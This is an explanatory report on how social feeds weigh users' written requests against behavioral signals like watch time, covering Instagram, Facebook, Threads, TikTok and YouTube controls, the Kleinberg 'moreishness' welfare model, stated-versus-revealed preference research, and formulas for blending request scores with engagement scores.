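# Stated Prompts versus Behavioral Signals in User-Controlled Recommendation

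## How feeds came to accept written requests

A recommender system is software that selects the few items a person will see next from a catalog too large to browse. Social networks and video services use these systems to fill their feeds, and for years the systems have relied mainly on behavior, such as what a person clicks, likes, skips or keeps watching. Since 2025, several of the largest feeds have also accepted written requests, in ordinary language, to show more or less of something.

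A person's written request can conflict with their viewing behavior. Suppose someone types "fewer disaster videos" into a video app's settings, but the app shows them a clip of a flood that evening and they watch it to the end. What the app recommends next depends on how its engineers have weighted the request against the completed view, which counts in favor of disaster videos.

### Retrieval, ranking and behavioral signals

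Meta's *How Does News Feed Predict What You Want to See?* (2021) reports that Facebook has trillions of posts, thousands of signals to evaluate for each person, and about a second to load the feed. No model can score everything in that time, so recommenders work in stages. Retrieval first picks a small pool of candidates from the whole catalog using fast methods, such as looking for items similar to those the person has recently watched. Ranking then scores the candidates with more compute-intensive models and puts them in order.

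Meta's *Facebook Reels AI system*, a public description that the company updated in June 2026, describes both stages for reels, its short videos. The system first collects reels from accounts the person follows and reels similar to ones they recently interacted with. A lightweight model cuts these to roughly 10 to 100. Other models then predict how the person will respond to each remaining reel, and the system orders the reels by a relevance score.

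Ranking can only reorder the candidates that retrieval supplies. If someone with no history of watching pottery videos asks for them, there may be none to rank. The system behind Instagram's current control, described in *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026), therefore fetches extra candidates for each requested interest before ranking begins.

The predictions come from behavioral signals, which are actions from which a system infers interest. Engineers also call them implicit feedback, because people don't perform them to give an opinion. Meta lists ten significant predictions for Facebook Reels, including how long a person will watch a reel and whether they will finish it or like it. All ten use the reels that the person has recently liked, watched, shared or commented on. One of the ten is the chance that the person will ask to see less of such content, so the system predicts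 even a complaint partly from past viewing. The inputs are more detailed on Threads, Meta's text-based network. Those listed in Meta's *Instagram Threads Feed AI system* include the time a person spent viewing each post over the past week and the posts they liked in the last 15 minutes. For TikTok, Netsafe's *Control your scroll*, a one-page guide for the public, lists watch time and whether the viewer finished a video, so the completed flood clip is ordinary evidence for such a system.

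Platforms came to rely on behavioral signals partly because they are so plentiful. Someone might press a "Show More" or "Show Less" button once a month but like or comment on posts every day, according to Meta's *The new AI-powered feature designed to improve Feed for everyone* (2022), and the company had a few orders of magnitude less data from the buttons than from ordinary interactions. Behavioral signals also cost the platform nothing extra to collect, since people produce them simply by using the app, and they predict well. PPC Land's *Meta lets Threads users boss the algorithm around for three days* credits improvements in Meta's recommendation models with raising time spent by 5% on Facebook and 6% on Instagram in the second quarter of 2025. Time spent is close to what the models are predicting, however, so these gains show that the models do well on their own target, which is narrower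 than giving people what they would ask for.

That target is engagement, the behavior that a feed's models predict and its operators usually want to increase. *Shape Your Feed* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2026), a paper from another team at Meta, defines the standard ranking problem as estimating the probability of engagement given the item, the person's past behavior and the current context, with no term for anything the person says.

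### From star ratings to topic sliders

People could rate items for recommenders long before they could write requests to them. Netflix collected ratings of one to five stars until 2017, when it changed to thumbs up and down, and YouTube had made a similar change in 2010. These ratings let people judge one item at a time, after watching it. Feeds later added more direct controls. Meta's *User Control*, a list updated in March 2026, includes "Interested" and "Not interested", an X that hides a post and trains the system to show fewer like it, a 30-day snooze on suggested posts, and "Hidden Words", which filters out posts containing chosen terms.

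For a long time, users controlled their feeds mainly by following accounts. Following gave them less control as feeds filled with recommended posts from strangers. According to a text in the Civic Tech Field Guide, linked to a Threads post by Instagram's head Adam Mosseri, the system learns from taps and viewing, "but you don't really get to tell it what you want." The text defends recommendations as something people value and attributes the unease about social media to this loss of agency.

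Buttons did little to fill the gap, because a single press is hard to interpret. In Meta's example, a person who presses "Show Less" on a cousin's post about a new convertible may be tired of the cousin or of cars. Meta dealt with this ambiguity, and with the shortage of presses, by relying on behavior. Its engineers first trained a model to predict what people would like or share, then adjusted it using the rarer "Show More" and "Show Less" data. The model turns a person's profile and recent activity into a list of numbers, does the same for each post, and uses the two lists to predict which button the person would press. It can do this even for people who have never pressed either button, by generalizing from their other interactions and from people with similar histories. Meta also noticed that some people liked a post and then asked to see less of it. The company suggested that they might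 have had enough of that kind of post, which is plausible, but a button press can't confirm it.

Topic sliders removed some of the guesswork by letting people choose a subject. In August 2024, Tubefilter's *Want a new For You Page?* reported that TikTok users could adjust how often they saw videos from categories such as "creative arts", "current affairs" and "humor". However, TikTok had fixed these categories in advance. Users could turn down current affairs as a whole, but they couldn't use the slider to request election coverage without news about floods.

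It is unclear whether many people wanted such controls. Social Media Today, a trade publication, argued that people complain about algorithms but generally leave the settings alone, so a control may be valuable mostly because it exists. The article gives no usage figures. TikTok's *More ways to discover new content and creators you love* (2025) reports more than 190 million uses of a different tool, its keyword filters. That total is large, but it doesn't include how many people used the filters, so it doesn't show how common the habit is.

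### What language models changed

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, allowed feeds to act on written requests. Xu and colleagues argue that pressing "Show Less" doesn't indicate whether a person dislikes a topic, its creator or its tone. They give the example of a request for more tech news without the AI hype, which no button could express. Their system passes such requests to a language model, which interprets them and updates a stored profile of the person's preferences. The model merges duplicate requests, strengthens recurring ones, removes contradictory records and adds related interests. People often combine passing and lasting wishes in one request, such as fewer political reels and more cooking, so the system also keeps a history of earlier requests.

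After interpreting a request, the system must compare it with the items. Production recommenders usually store a video or post as numeric codes chosen for speed, which a language model cannot read. Xu and colleagues therefore decode them into words, such as topic labels and facts about the creator, before a model judges whether each item fits. They also restrict the results to items that the platform can serve, because a language model may otherwise suggest items that do not exist.

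Because language models can write as well as read, they made possible a second kind of control, the interest profile, which is a readable list of what the system treats as a person's interests. In the system that Guo and colleagues describe, a model reads a selection of the person's recent activity and proposes interests in plain words. A separate step searches the person's history for events that support each proposal, and the chosen setting requires at least three. Interests the person types in need no such support, since people may reasonably ask for something they have never watched.

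Doing this for everyone had been too expensive. In one of Meta's benchmarks, running Google's general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Pro cost about 216 times as much as running a small reference model. Meta uses a small specialized model to write the profiles and updates them piece by piece as new activity arrives, instead of rereading a person's whole history each time.

### The controls in late 2026

Of the current controls, Instagram's is the most thoroughly documented. Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025) announced the launch of Your Algorithm for Reels in December 2025. The company extended the feature to Explore in April 2026 and to the main feed in June. The control shows a summary of a person's interests and lets them type in topics they want to see more or less of. Tessa Lyons, a vice president of product at Instagram, told Good Morning America (*Instagram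 gives users control of their algorithms in new feature*, 2025) that AI generates the summary from people's activity and that they can remove what it gets wrong. People can word their topics freely, but the system converts what they type to a standardized interest before storing it. According to Guo and colleagues, accepted additions and removals override later inferences from behavior until the person changes them, while the person's reactions to the videos that follow are added to their ordinary behavioral history.

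Facebook's version, also called Your Algorithm, began with a list of topics and has accepted free text since October 2026. Hutchinson (2026), in *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*, quotes the company's promise that people can say what they want "in your own words" and that recommendations will update in real time. Pressing "Interested" or "Not interested" may now bring up a question about the reason, which partly solves the problem that a reaction alone doesn't show why someone reacted. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls*, reports Meta's explanation that Facebook builds the list of interests from each person's actions in the app and gives newly added topics extra weight for a limited period.

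Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026) introduced a way for Threads users to make requests in February. A person writes a public post that begins with "Dear Algo" and says in their own words what they want to see more or less of. Their feed adjusts for three days, and other people can repost the request to apply it to their own feeds. Meta does not explain in the announcement how it weighs the request against viewing times and likes. Social Media Today, writing about the earlier test, expected that engaging with the requested posts could make the change last longer, which would mean that a person's behavior could sustain the change after the request expired.

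TikTok's Manage Topics lets people adjust more than ten set topics but does not accept free text. TikTok says the settings influence how often a topic appears but do not eliminate it. The company presents them as an addition to the other ways people shape the feed, including liking videos, searching, and watching. People who want to keep something out have to use the keyword filter, which accepts their own words and can also filter synonyms.

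YouTube first tested free-text prompts that changed the recommendations on the existing Home page, as Social Media Today reported. It now gives each prompt a separate custom feed, which the viewer opens from the top of Home. *YouTube lifts custom feed limit to 3, or 8 for Premium members* (Rijo, 2026) describes the October 22 rollout to signed-in viewers in the United States who use YouTube in English. *YouTube expands custom feeds and offers new partnership options* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported an expansion on November 8, so the October limits may no longer hold.

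The separate feed keeps a prompt from competing directly with the history behind Home, but the two feeds are still connected. YouTube says that videos watched in a custom feed enter the viewer's standard watch history and may influence Home. The custom feeds also disappear if the viewer pauses or turns off watch history, according to Rijo, so a person must supply behavioral signals to make a written request on YouTube.

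The evidence for X comes from the press rather than the company. According to Android Authority, an algorithm that uses Grok, the chatbot associated with X, to show people more of what they like dates to September 2025. PhoneArena reported that X's owner, Elon Musk, had announced that users would soon be able to adjust their feeds. X released the code of its For You feed in January 2026, and PPC Land says the feed ranks posts by predicted engagement. It is unclear from these accounts how a request to Grok would affect that ranking.

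Bluesky, a smaller network, lets outside developers publish feeds that people can choose alongside the default one. Bonsai, a research prototype, uses this feature to build a feed from a person's free-text description.

These designs would handle a request for fewer disaster videos differently. On Instagram, the request should outweigh a flood clip the person watched to the end. On TikTok, the closest available setting would only reduce videos on a broad topic, and the finished clip would still influence recommendations. Feeds may not behave as their operators describe, so researchers need to measure which signal decides what appears next, by what mechanism and for how long. A settings page that lists "fewer disaster videos" shows what the system has stored, but researchers also need to find out how much that reveals about what is choosing the videos.

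## What people say and what they do as evidence of what they want

Someone who asks a video app for fewer disaster videos and then watches a flood clip to the end has given the app conflicting evidence about what they want. How much weight the request and the viewing each deserve depends on what each is evidence of. What people choose in the moment can differ from what they say they want, and both can differ from what they would endorse on reflection. The app can record only the first two, so its engineers have to infer from them what the person would endorse.

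Using behavior as evidence of what people want assumes that they choose what they want, an assumption economists call revealed preference. Using requests as evidence assumes that people know what they want and report it accurately. A typed request looks more like a considered judgment because it takes some thought, but people can also type one in a moment of irritation. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) argues that when people have had time to reflect, their statements come closer than their behavior to their actual preferences, but concedes that "true" preferences may be impossible to establish.

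### Fear, good intentions and tastes without words

Suppose the person watching the flood clip lives beside a river and watches out of fear. Finishing the clip is good evidence that flood clips hold their attention, and a system that predicts they will finish another will probably be right, but it is poor evidence that they are glad they watched. Their request for "fewer disaster videos" is also flawed, because it would cover a warning about their own river, which they would certainly want to see. On reflection, they might want local warnings and no footage from anywhere else, but they haven't expressed that by watching or typing.

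Someone may ask for history documentaries and never open one. *Behaviorism is Not Enough* (Ekstrand and Willemsen, 2016) describes two ways to read such a mismatch. The person may not understand their own desires, in which case a system would do better to ignore the request and follow the behavior. Or they may be unhappy with what they watch and want to change it, in which case recommendations based on past viewing will reinforce the habit. *Large Language Models are Competitive Near Cold-start Recommenders* (Sanner, Balog and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier research in which people subscribed to podcasts they aspired to hear but listened to different ones.

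Not opening a documentary is weak evidence that a person doesn't want documentaries. The app may be offering two-hour films late at night to someone who would happily watch a short one on a Sunday afternoon. Before dismissing a request for documentaries, a designer would want to know whether the app ever offered the person a suitable one, and whether they would repeat the request after looking at their viewing record.

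Behavior has a clearer advantage when people can't put a taste into words. In *Who doesn't like dinosaurs?*, Schnabel, Ramos and Amershi (2020) asked 23 people recruited at a large software company to pick their favorites from 12 articles and 12 images and explain each choice. Some gave reasons that would be easy to put in a request, such as a hobby. Others described a felt reaction, such as finding a picture beautiful or being reminded of home, which the researchers note is typically hard to articulate. Felt reactions came up in 77% of the explanations for images and 32% of those for articles. Someone whose taste in videos depends on pacing or a speaker's voice may have nothing useful to type, yet recognize a good video within seconds. If short videos resemble images more than articles in this respect, which seems likely, a text box will miss much of what people like about them.

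### Why longer use can accompany lower welfare

The frightened viewer shows that people sometimes watch what they would rather not. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model this mathematically in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*. They begin with a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The guest may want the host to refill the bowl or to move it out of reach. If the bowl had held salad, the host could be fairly confident that the guest wanted more.

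The model divides each person into an impulsive self, which reacts to the item on the screen, and a reflective self, which looks ahead. Kleinberg and his coauthors assume that the reflective self's preferences are the person's real ones, and everything the model implies about welfare depends on this assumption.

A person in the model views items one after another. Four quantities determine how the session goes:

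- *v* is the average value of an item to the reflective self, for as long as that self is still interested.
- *W* is the value of whatever else the person could be doing, which they give up with each item.
- *q* is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self is still interested. The researchers call this the content's span.
- *p* is the probability that an item appeals to the impulsive self, in which case the person moves straight on to the next one without considering whether to leave. The researchers call this "moreishness".

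The session then falls into two parts. While the reflective self is interested, the person views 1/(1 − *q*) items on average and gains *v* − *W* from each. Once that interest ends, the person would like to leave but stays for as long as the impulsive self keeps responding. This adds *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, and each of them costs *W* and gives nothing back. Adding the two parts together gives:

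Expected net benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

Expected session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

The reflective self also decides whether to open the app. It anticipates the unwanted viewing, and the person stays away if the expected net benefit is negative.

Moreishness makes sessions longer and people worse off, so session length alone is ambiguous. Suppose *W* is 1 and *v* is 3. An app with a span of 0.8 and no moreishness produces sessions of five items on average, with a net benefit of 10. An app with a span of 0.5 and a moreishness of 0.75 also averages five items per session, but its net benefit is only 1.

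The problem gets worse when a platform adjusts its content to increase engagement. In the table below, span stays at 0.5 while moreishness rises. One column keeps the value of each item at 3. The last column assumes that enjoyment rises with moreishness, so each item's value is 3 + 2*p*.

| Moreishness (*p*) | Session length, if the person opens the app | Net benefit, value fixed | Net benefit, value rising |
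|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 | 3.2 |
| 0.88 | 9.3 | Stays away | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 11 | Stays away | Stays away |

With value fixed, every increase in session length leaves the person worse off. Sessions are longest exactly when the net benefit reaches zero, and any further increase makes the person quit. Kleinberg and his coauthors prove that this holds generally when only moreishness changes. It would explain why some of the heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts. With value rising, engagement and benefit grow together at first and then diverge, so a platform could start by improving people's lives and continue after it had stopped doing so, while its main metric kept rising.

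The platform in the model aims only to make people happy, but it goes wrong because it treats session length as a measure of happiness. Session length can mislead even without impulsive viewing. A long series of instructional videos may keep someone watching longer than a single good one because it takes them longer to learn what they came for. Maximizing engagement is still close to the best policy in the model when no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable.

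A platform can't observe moreishness directly, but it can ask people about it. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest surveying people after their sessions. If satisfaction rises with session length and then falls, the content is probably both valuable and moreish. They also suggest asking people how much unwanted time they spend on the platform. Surveys produce far less data than behavior does, so they propose using surveys to judge how far the platform can trust its engagement figures. They warn against only minimizing regretted time, because it also falls when people quit the platform.

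The model doesn't include written requests, but one of its results helps explain what a request could do. When a feed mixes several kinds of content, its moreishness is the average of theirs, weighted by how often each appears. Suppose half of a feed is disaster clips with a moreishness of 0.9 and the rest has a moreishness of 0.3, for an average of 0.6. Cutting disaster clips to a tenth of the feed lowers the average to 0.36. If nothing else changes, unwanted viewing falls from 1.5 items a session to about 0.6, which leaves the person better off but lowers the engagement the platform records.

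Kleinberg and his coauthors present a theoretical model and do not estimate how moreish any real feed is. The model concerns how long people stay, which is a simpler question than what they pick. They show that engagement can grow whether users' welfare rises or falls.

### The argument for trusting behavior

Engineers nonetheless have serious reasons to prefer behavioral signals. Their argument has four premises:

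1. Watching something takes time, whereas asking for it takes almost none, so choices show what people value.
2. Behavior is plentiful and current, and statements are scarce.
3. Behavior predicts what people will do next better than their statements do.
4. When words and behavior disagree, people have misdescribed themselves.

If all four hold, a feed should follow the behavior.

Spending time on an item does not prove that a person valued it. When the next video starts by itself, people have to decide to stop but not to keep watching. People in the model spend time on every item, including those that give them nothing. Ekstrand and Willemsen add that people may act as they do because they have no meaningful alternative. For example, watching flood clips in a feed full of them reveals little about what someone would choose from a wider selection.

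Behavioral data is more plentiful than explicit feedback, and Meta found that few people pressed its "Show More" and "Show Less" buttons. More data reduces random error, but it doesn't remove a consistent bias. If sessions run longer than people want, recording a million of them will give a very precise estimate of how long people stay, but it won't improve the estimate of how long they wanted to stay. Where impulse and reflection agree, as they probably do for much ordinary entertainment, the bias is small and the quantity of data is an advantage.

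The premise about prediction has the most practical support. Ekstrand and Willemsen accept that behavioral data predicts behavior very well, and they cite a judgment, based on experience at Netflix and elsewhere, that implicit signals "almost always" beat explicit ones. But predicting the next view is narrower than giving people what they want, as Neil Hunt said of Netflix at a 2014 conference. The company's key measure was whether people watched movies, and it couldn't distinguish between someone who was getting value from the service and someone who was addicted to it.

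The argument depends most on its remaining claim, that people who say one thing and do another have misdescribed themselves. This is sometimes true. But someone who only imagines that they like documentaries leaves the same viewing record as someone who likes them and keeps getting distracted. We can't tell from behavior which of them is using the app, so always following behavior means assuming an answer. That assumption matters most for people who are trying to change. Ekstrand and Willemsen's examples include eating healthier food and escaping a feed full of "hate-reads", posts that people read because they dislike them.

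Ekstrand and Willemsen want to add people's statements to the behavioral data. They cite Buzzr, a news recommender that produced more useful recommendations when it considered the feeds people had subscribed to. Their paper is mainly an argument, though, and leaves open how often people's statements would improve on the behavioral evidence.

### What goes wrong when people say what they want

What people say can also be inaccurate. For example, people tend to overstate what they would pay for something when they don't have to pay it. Economists have repeatedly measured this error, called hypothetical bias. They can do so by comparing people's answers with the prices people accept in an auction or lottery that commits them to buy.

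Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020), in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, combined 115 comparisons from 77 studies of this kind. On average, people overstated what they would pay by 21%. The overstatement was larger for more valuable products and for specialty goods. Asking people to choose among hypothetical products and working out their prices from those choices gave a bias about ten percentage points larger than asking directly, although many researchers had expected this indirect method to be more accurate.

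Other reviews report much larger figures. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, an analysis of 462 observations from 87 valuation studies, reports overstatement by a factor of two. *The criterion validity of willingness to pay methods* reports an average of 3.2 times the actual payment across 159 comparisons. The type of goods may explain part of the difference, since Schmidt and Bijmolt studied private consumer goods and note that earlier meta-analyses focused on public ones. The direction of the bias is consistent, but its size depends heavily on what people are valuing and how researchers ask.

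None of these studies concerns feeds. Someone who requests documentaries gives up no viewing time by asking, just as someone who names a price in a survey gives up no money. But the comparison is imperfect, because the request changes the person's own feed. A uniform bias would also do little harm, since someone who overstated their interest in every topic by a fifth would still rank the topics in the same order. The risk is that people overstate some interests more than others, such as documentaries more than cooking clips. This is plausible because Schmidt and Bijmolt found that the bias varies by type of product.

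Uneven overstatement could also result from social desirability, the tendency to give answers that make a good impression. Kim and colleagues tried to limit this in their study of news by not labeling any posts as divisive and by having people design feeds for fictional characters instead of defending their own habits. They did not measure how much these precautions changed the answers. The pressure presumably varies with the audience. A "Dear Algo" request on Threads is a public post, so people may ask for more admirable things there than in a private settings menu.

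People may also forget what they like when facing an empty text box. A study by Sanner and colleagues provides a test of this. Raters described their taste in movies, named five movies they liked, and then described their taste again with those five in view. If forgetting were a serious problem, the second description should have produced better recommendations, but the two performed equally well. This suggests that most people remember the main features of their taste in movies. It is weaker evidence about whether they would remember a minor interest or update a request they wrote six months ago.

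Vagueness looks like a more serious problem. One of Sanner's raters said they liked comedies because comedies made them happy, which gives a system little help in choosing among comedies. Letting people edit their profiles doesn't necessarily make them more precise. Radlinski, Balog and colleagues (2022) report in *On Natural Language User Profiles for Transparent and Scrutable Recommendation* that people failed to improve their results when early information-filtering systems let them do this. Those systems were much worse at interpreting language than current ones, and the researchers think the idea deserves another trial. Even a clear aim may not be enough if people can't recognize what would satisfy it. Two participants in Kim's study wanted educational and trustworthy news feeds but didn't know which outlets were reliable, and they ended up choosing attention-grabbing posts. A system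 with access to ratings of news sources might have carried out their wishes better than they did.

### A test with news quality

Kim and colleagues studied the gap between what young Americans who get news from social media say and what they do. They surveyed and interviewed participants in October and December 2024, and their final sample had 20 people aged 19 to 24, half of them women.

Participants first had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight real Facebook posts and react to them instinctively. The posts ranged from fact-checks and science stories to a conspiracy theory and highly partisan material. The researchers counted each participant's interactions as a measure of revealed preference. They then showed participants eight different posts of the same kinds and gave them ten coins to distribute according to how much they would like to see similar content in an ideal feed.

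The participants expressed a preference for high-quality sources by giving them significantly more coins, but they did not interact with those sources significantly more often. One participant said that liking a single conspiracy post had once brought a flood of similar, unwanted content.

In the interviews, each participant chose a fictional user and built an ideal news feed for that person from 15 posts. The researchers compared the results with a feed that ranked the same posts by their original engagement on Facebook. The participants' feeds put trustworthy sources nearer the top. They also overlapped with the engagement ranking less than randomly ordered feeds did, a moderately large difference (Cohen's *d* of −0.67, *p* = 0.01). Participants were generally more satisfied with the feeds they had built. Four of the 20 produced feeds much like the engagement ranking, including two who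 deliberately thought like a company trying to keep people on its site.

The study does not show how common the gap is, because Kim and colleagues wanted to interview people who had one and excluded four who did not. This selection makes a difference between coins and reactions much more likely in the final sample. Participants also reacted under a timer and were told to be instinctive, but they distributed their coins without a timer. This imitates scrolling and reflecting reasonably well, but some of the gap may come from the time pressure rather than from the difference between words and actions.

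In the interviews, the engagement ranking reflected what Facebook's users had reacted to, while the participants built ideal feeds for imaginary people. The low overlap therefore shows that these participants disagreed with the crowd about what a good news feed contains, not that they disagreed with their own behavior. The coin task has some support as a measure of considered judgment, since the participants' coin rankings resembled the feeds they later built more than they resembled the engagement ranking. Finding out whether people would be happy living with such feeds would take experiments that rank real feeds by what people say they want.

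### How much a written preference predicts

Even imperfect statements may help a recommender find things people like. Sanner and colleagues ran an early test of this in 2023 with 153 raters. Each wrote a short description of the movies they liked and another of those they disliked, and named five examples of each. Describing what they liked took a median of 67 seconds, while naming five movies they liked took 174 seconds.

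The raters then scored 40 movies from one to five. Half came from random samples of more and less popular titles, and the rest were recommendations based on either the raters' examples or descriptions. The researchers compared a language model that used the written descriptions with conventional methods, which look for patterns in many people's ratings. They scored each method by how well it placed a rater's favorites in its top ten, with 1 as a perfect order. The table shows some results for the randomly sampled movies and for those the raters had not seen.

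| Method | Randomly sampled movies | Unseen movies |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.532 | 0.511 |
| Most popular first | 0.624 | 0.534 |
| Best conventional method, using liked movies | 0.644 | 0.577 |
| Language model, using the description | 0.650 | 0.571 |
| Language model, using description and liked movies | 0.640 | 0.570 |

A minute of writing did about as well as five chosen examples. The differences between the last three rows are smaller than the margins of error, which run from about 0.03 to 0.04. On the random samples, even ranking movies by popularity did nearly as well. Combining the two kinds of information helped little, and adding descriptions of what people disliked made no meaningful difference. This last result suggests that complaints may do little to improve a feed, but the researchers measured how well the model found movies people would like, not how well it removed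 what they wanted to avoid.

The experiment provides less evidence about conflicts between words and behavior. Sanner and colleagues collected both kinds of preference from the same people in one sitting, to make them as consistent as possible. Their examples were also movies that people named, not records of what they had watched. On average, raters had not seen 73% of the movies they scored, and judged those from a picture and a short synopsis. Much of the experiment therefore tested whether one statement predicts another, whereas a feed's engineers would want to know whether the description predicts what people watch.

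More recent work gives text a larger role. *Text as the Richest Preference Signal* (Cruz, Kleinberg and Abebe, 2026) compared three ways to represent a person's preferences. The first was a table of which people had interacted with which items. Collaborative filtering usually relies on such a table to make predictions for one person from the histories of similar people. The second was a free-form text profile of the person's preferences, and the third was a set of readable features that a language model extracted from that profile.

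When people had little history, predictions from text were substantially better than those from collaborative filtering, and they remained competitive as histories grew. The extracted features kept most of the predictive information in the text, which would be useful in practice because a short list of features is easier for people to inspect than a long description. Simple combinations of all three representations gave the best predictions.

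Cruz and colleagues thus reached a different result from Sanner's on combining text with examples, possibly because the amount of history differed. Five favorite movies may add little to a paragraph describing the same taste, whereas a long record can contain interests that the person never thought to mention. If so, text and behavior are each useful partly because of what the other leaves out, and a feed that used only one would discard information.

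How far these findings apply to typed requests depends on where the text comes from. *Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations Using Natural Language User Profiles* (2024) states that no large open dataset of preferences expressed in language existed and that collecting one would be difficult and expensive, so the researchers generated profiles from people's reviews and ratings instead. Such a profile describes a person's reactions to things they have already tried. It may predict well without including any of the wishes that a request can express but a history can't, such as the wish to start watching documentaries.

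High average accuracy can also hide failures in conflict cases, where the request and the history favor different items. If someone's words and behavior agree about most topics, a system can ignore the request about floods and still make good predictions overall. Builders of recommenders have little research to guide them here. In *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us*, Higley, Burke and colleagues (2025) describe building POPROX, a research platform that emails people personalized selections of Associated Press articles. They wanted to let subscribers declare their interests, as commercial news services commonly do, but could not find any news-recommendation papers that used such declarations as preference signals. They suspected that the lack of public data was partly responsible.

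Higley and colleagues let subscribers rate their interest in 14 topics and added those ratings to a system that had relied on clicks. They found it "not straightforward" to decide how much weight to give each. Changing the ratings should noticeably change the recommended articles, but few standard accuracy measures show whether a system has respected what people asked for. The team therefore still judges the balance largely by reading the recommendations, a method they do not find entirely satisfactory.

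## How a system combines a request with predicted engagement

Ranking models work with numbers, so a system that accepts written requests must turn each request into a score and combine it with its existing scores. POPROX's builders found it difficult to decide how much weight to give people's statements. Part of the difficulty is that the same weight can have a large or negligible effect depending on the scores it multiplies.

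Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, propose a simple rule. Their method leaves a conventional recommender in place and adds one term to its score:

score(*u*, *i*, *r*) = base(*u*, *i*) + *w* × *v*(*u*, *i*, *r*)

- *u* is the user, *i* is the item and *r* is the text of the request.
- base(*u*, *i*) is the base score, which the system would use if there were no request. It is itself a weighted sum, Σ *w*ₖ *f*ₖ(*u*, *i*). Each *f*ₖ is one signal, such as the probability that this user will like this item, and *w*ₖ is the weight on that signal.
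- *v*(*u*, *i*, *r*) is the request score, an estimate of how satisfied the user would be with the item given the request.
- *w* is the request weight. At zero, the system ignores the request.

The rule treats a request as one more signal alongside predicted likes and comments, so requests are easy to add to an existing feed. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarizes a workshop with staff from seven large platforms. It reports that the core of a ranking algorithm is typically a weighted sum of engagement predictions, often with hundreds more terms and adjustments.

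### The threshold between two items

Take a conflict case in which the history favors item A and the request favors item B. B ranks above A when its total score is higher:

base(B) + *w* × *v*(B) > base(A) + *w* × *v*(A)

Since B fits the request better, *v*(B) − *v*(A) is positive, and we can rearrange this as:

*w* > (base(A) − base(B)) / (*v*(B) − *v*(A))

The request weight must exceed the gap in base scores divided by the gap in request scores.

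Suppose a person who often finishes flood clips asks for pottery videos instead of disaster footage. Item A is a flood clip with a base score of 0.60 and a request score of 0.10. Item B is a pottery video with a base score of 0.35 and a request score of 0.90. The threshold is the difference in base scores divided by the difference in request scores, which is 0.25 / 0.80, or 0.3125.

| Request weight (*w*) | Flood clip (A) | Pottery video (B) | Ranked first |
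|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.35 | A |
| 0.2 | 0.62 | 0.53 | A |
| 0.3125 | 0.631 | 0.631 | Tie |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.80 | B |
| 1 | 0.70 | 1.25 | B |

Every pair of items has its own threshold, so one weight can enforce a request against some clips and fail against others. A more gripping flood clip might have a base score of 0.85 and the same request score of 0.10. The pottery video outranks it only if *w* exceeds 0.625, so at a weight of 0.5 the feed would show the gripping flood clip first, then the pottery video, then the ordinary flood clip. A soft weight is therefore least effective against the items a person finds hardest to resist, which may be the ones they most wanted to avoid.

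Some evidence suggests that base scores tend to favor posts that conflict with users' stated values. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study that surveyed 715 X users about their personal values and compared the posts in each user's Following feed with those in the algorithmic For You feed. Posts at odds with a user's values were more likely to be amplified than posts in line with them. The study measured broad values, such as humility and hedonism, rather than requests to the feed. If the pattern extends to requests, the gap in base scores will often be large when someone asks for a change.

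Some systems use a blended form of the rule, as Meta's Shape Your Feed does:

score = α × request score + (1 − α) × base score

Here α runs from 0 to 1, and raising it also reduces the influence of the base score. B ranks first when α / (1 − α) exceeds 0.3125, so α must exceed 0.3125 / 1.3125, or about 0.24. The two forms produce the same order whenever *w* equals α / (1 − α), but their weights are easy to confuse. A weight of 0.5 in the blended form corresponds to 1 in the additive form, and 0.9 corresponds to 9.

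### Why equal weights can have unequal effects

Setting α to 0.5 lets the request and predicted engagement change an item's total equally only if their scores span equally wide ranges. Suppose the model judging the request gives scores between 0.45 and 0.55, while base scores for engagement run from 0.02 to 0.90. The request can then change an item's total by at most 0.05 (half of 0.10), while engagement can change it by up to 0.44 (half of 0.88), nearly nine times as much. The designer would have to set α at about 0.90 to give the two scores the same reach.

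Statisticians know this problem from composite indicators, which add several measures into a single score. *Ratings and rankings* (2011) reports that the stated weights in such indicators hardly ever match each measure's actual importance. The ratio of two weights shows only how much of one measure makes up for a loss in the other. In most of the cases the paper examined, developers could not adjust the weights to give each measure its stated importance, because the measures were correlated. Requests and engagement are probably correlated too, since people often ask for things they already watch.

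Twitter first set the published weights for its feed so that each kind of engagement would contribute nearly equally to the score on average, according to company documentation quoted in the *Engagement Weight Calculator*. Rare actions therefore needed large weights. In one of the calculator's examples, a 1% chance of a reply that the post's author then engages with adds 0.75 to the score, while a 20% chance of a like adds 0.10. These figures imply that the reply's weight is 150 times the like's, though the reply adds only 7.5 times as much to the score.

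Even the size of a score change is not enough to predict how many more people will see an item. Twitter's code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan warned against assuming that this gave the posts two to four times the reach. The effect depends on the user, the post and how people respond to what they see, so only an experiment can measure it.

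Carroll and colleagues got better results from combining ranks than from adding raw scores. They ranked all the movies once by base score and once by request score, then combined each movie's two ranks. They suspect that raw scores did worse because the two sets of scores were distributed very differently between 0 and 1. Ranks remove that difference because the distance from first place to last is the same in both lists.

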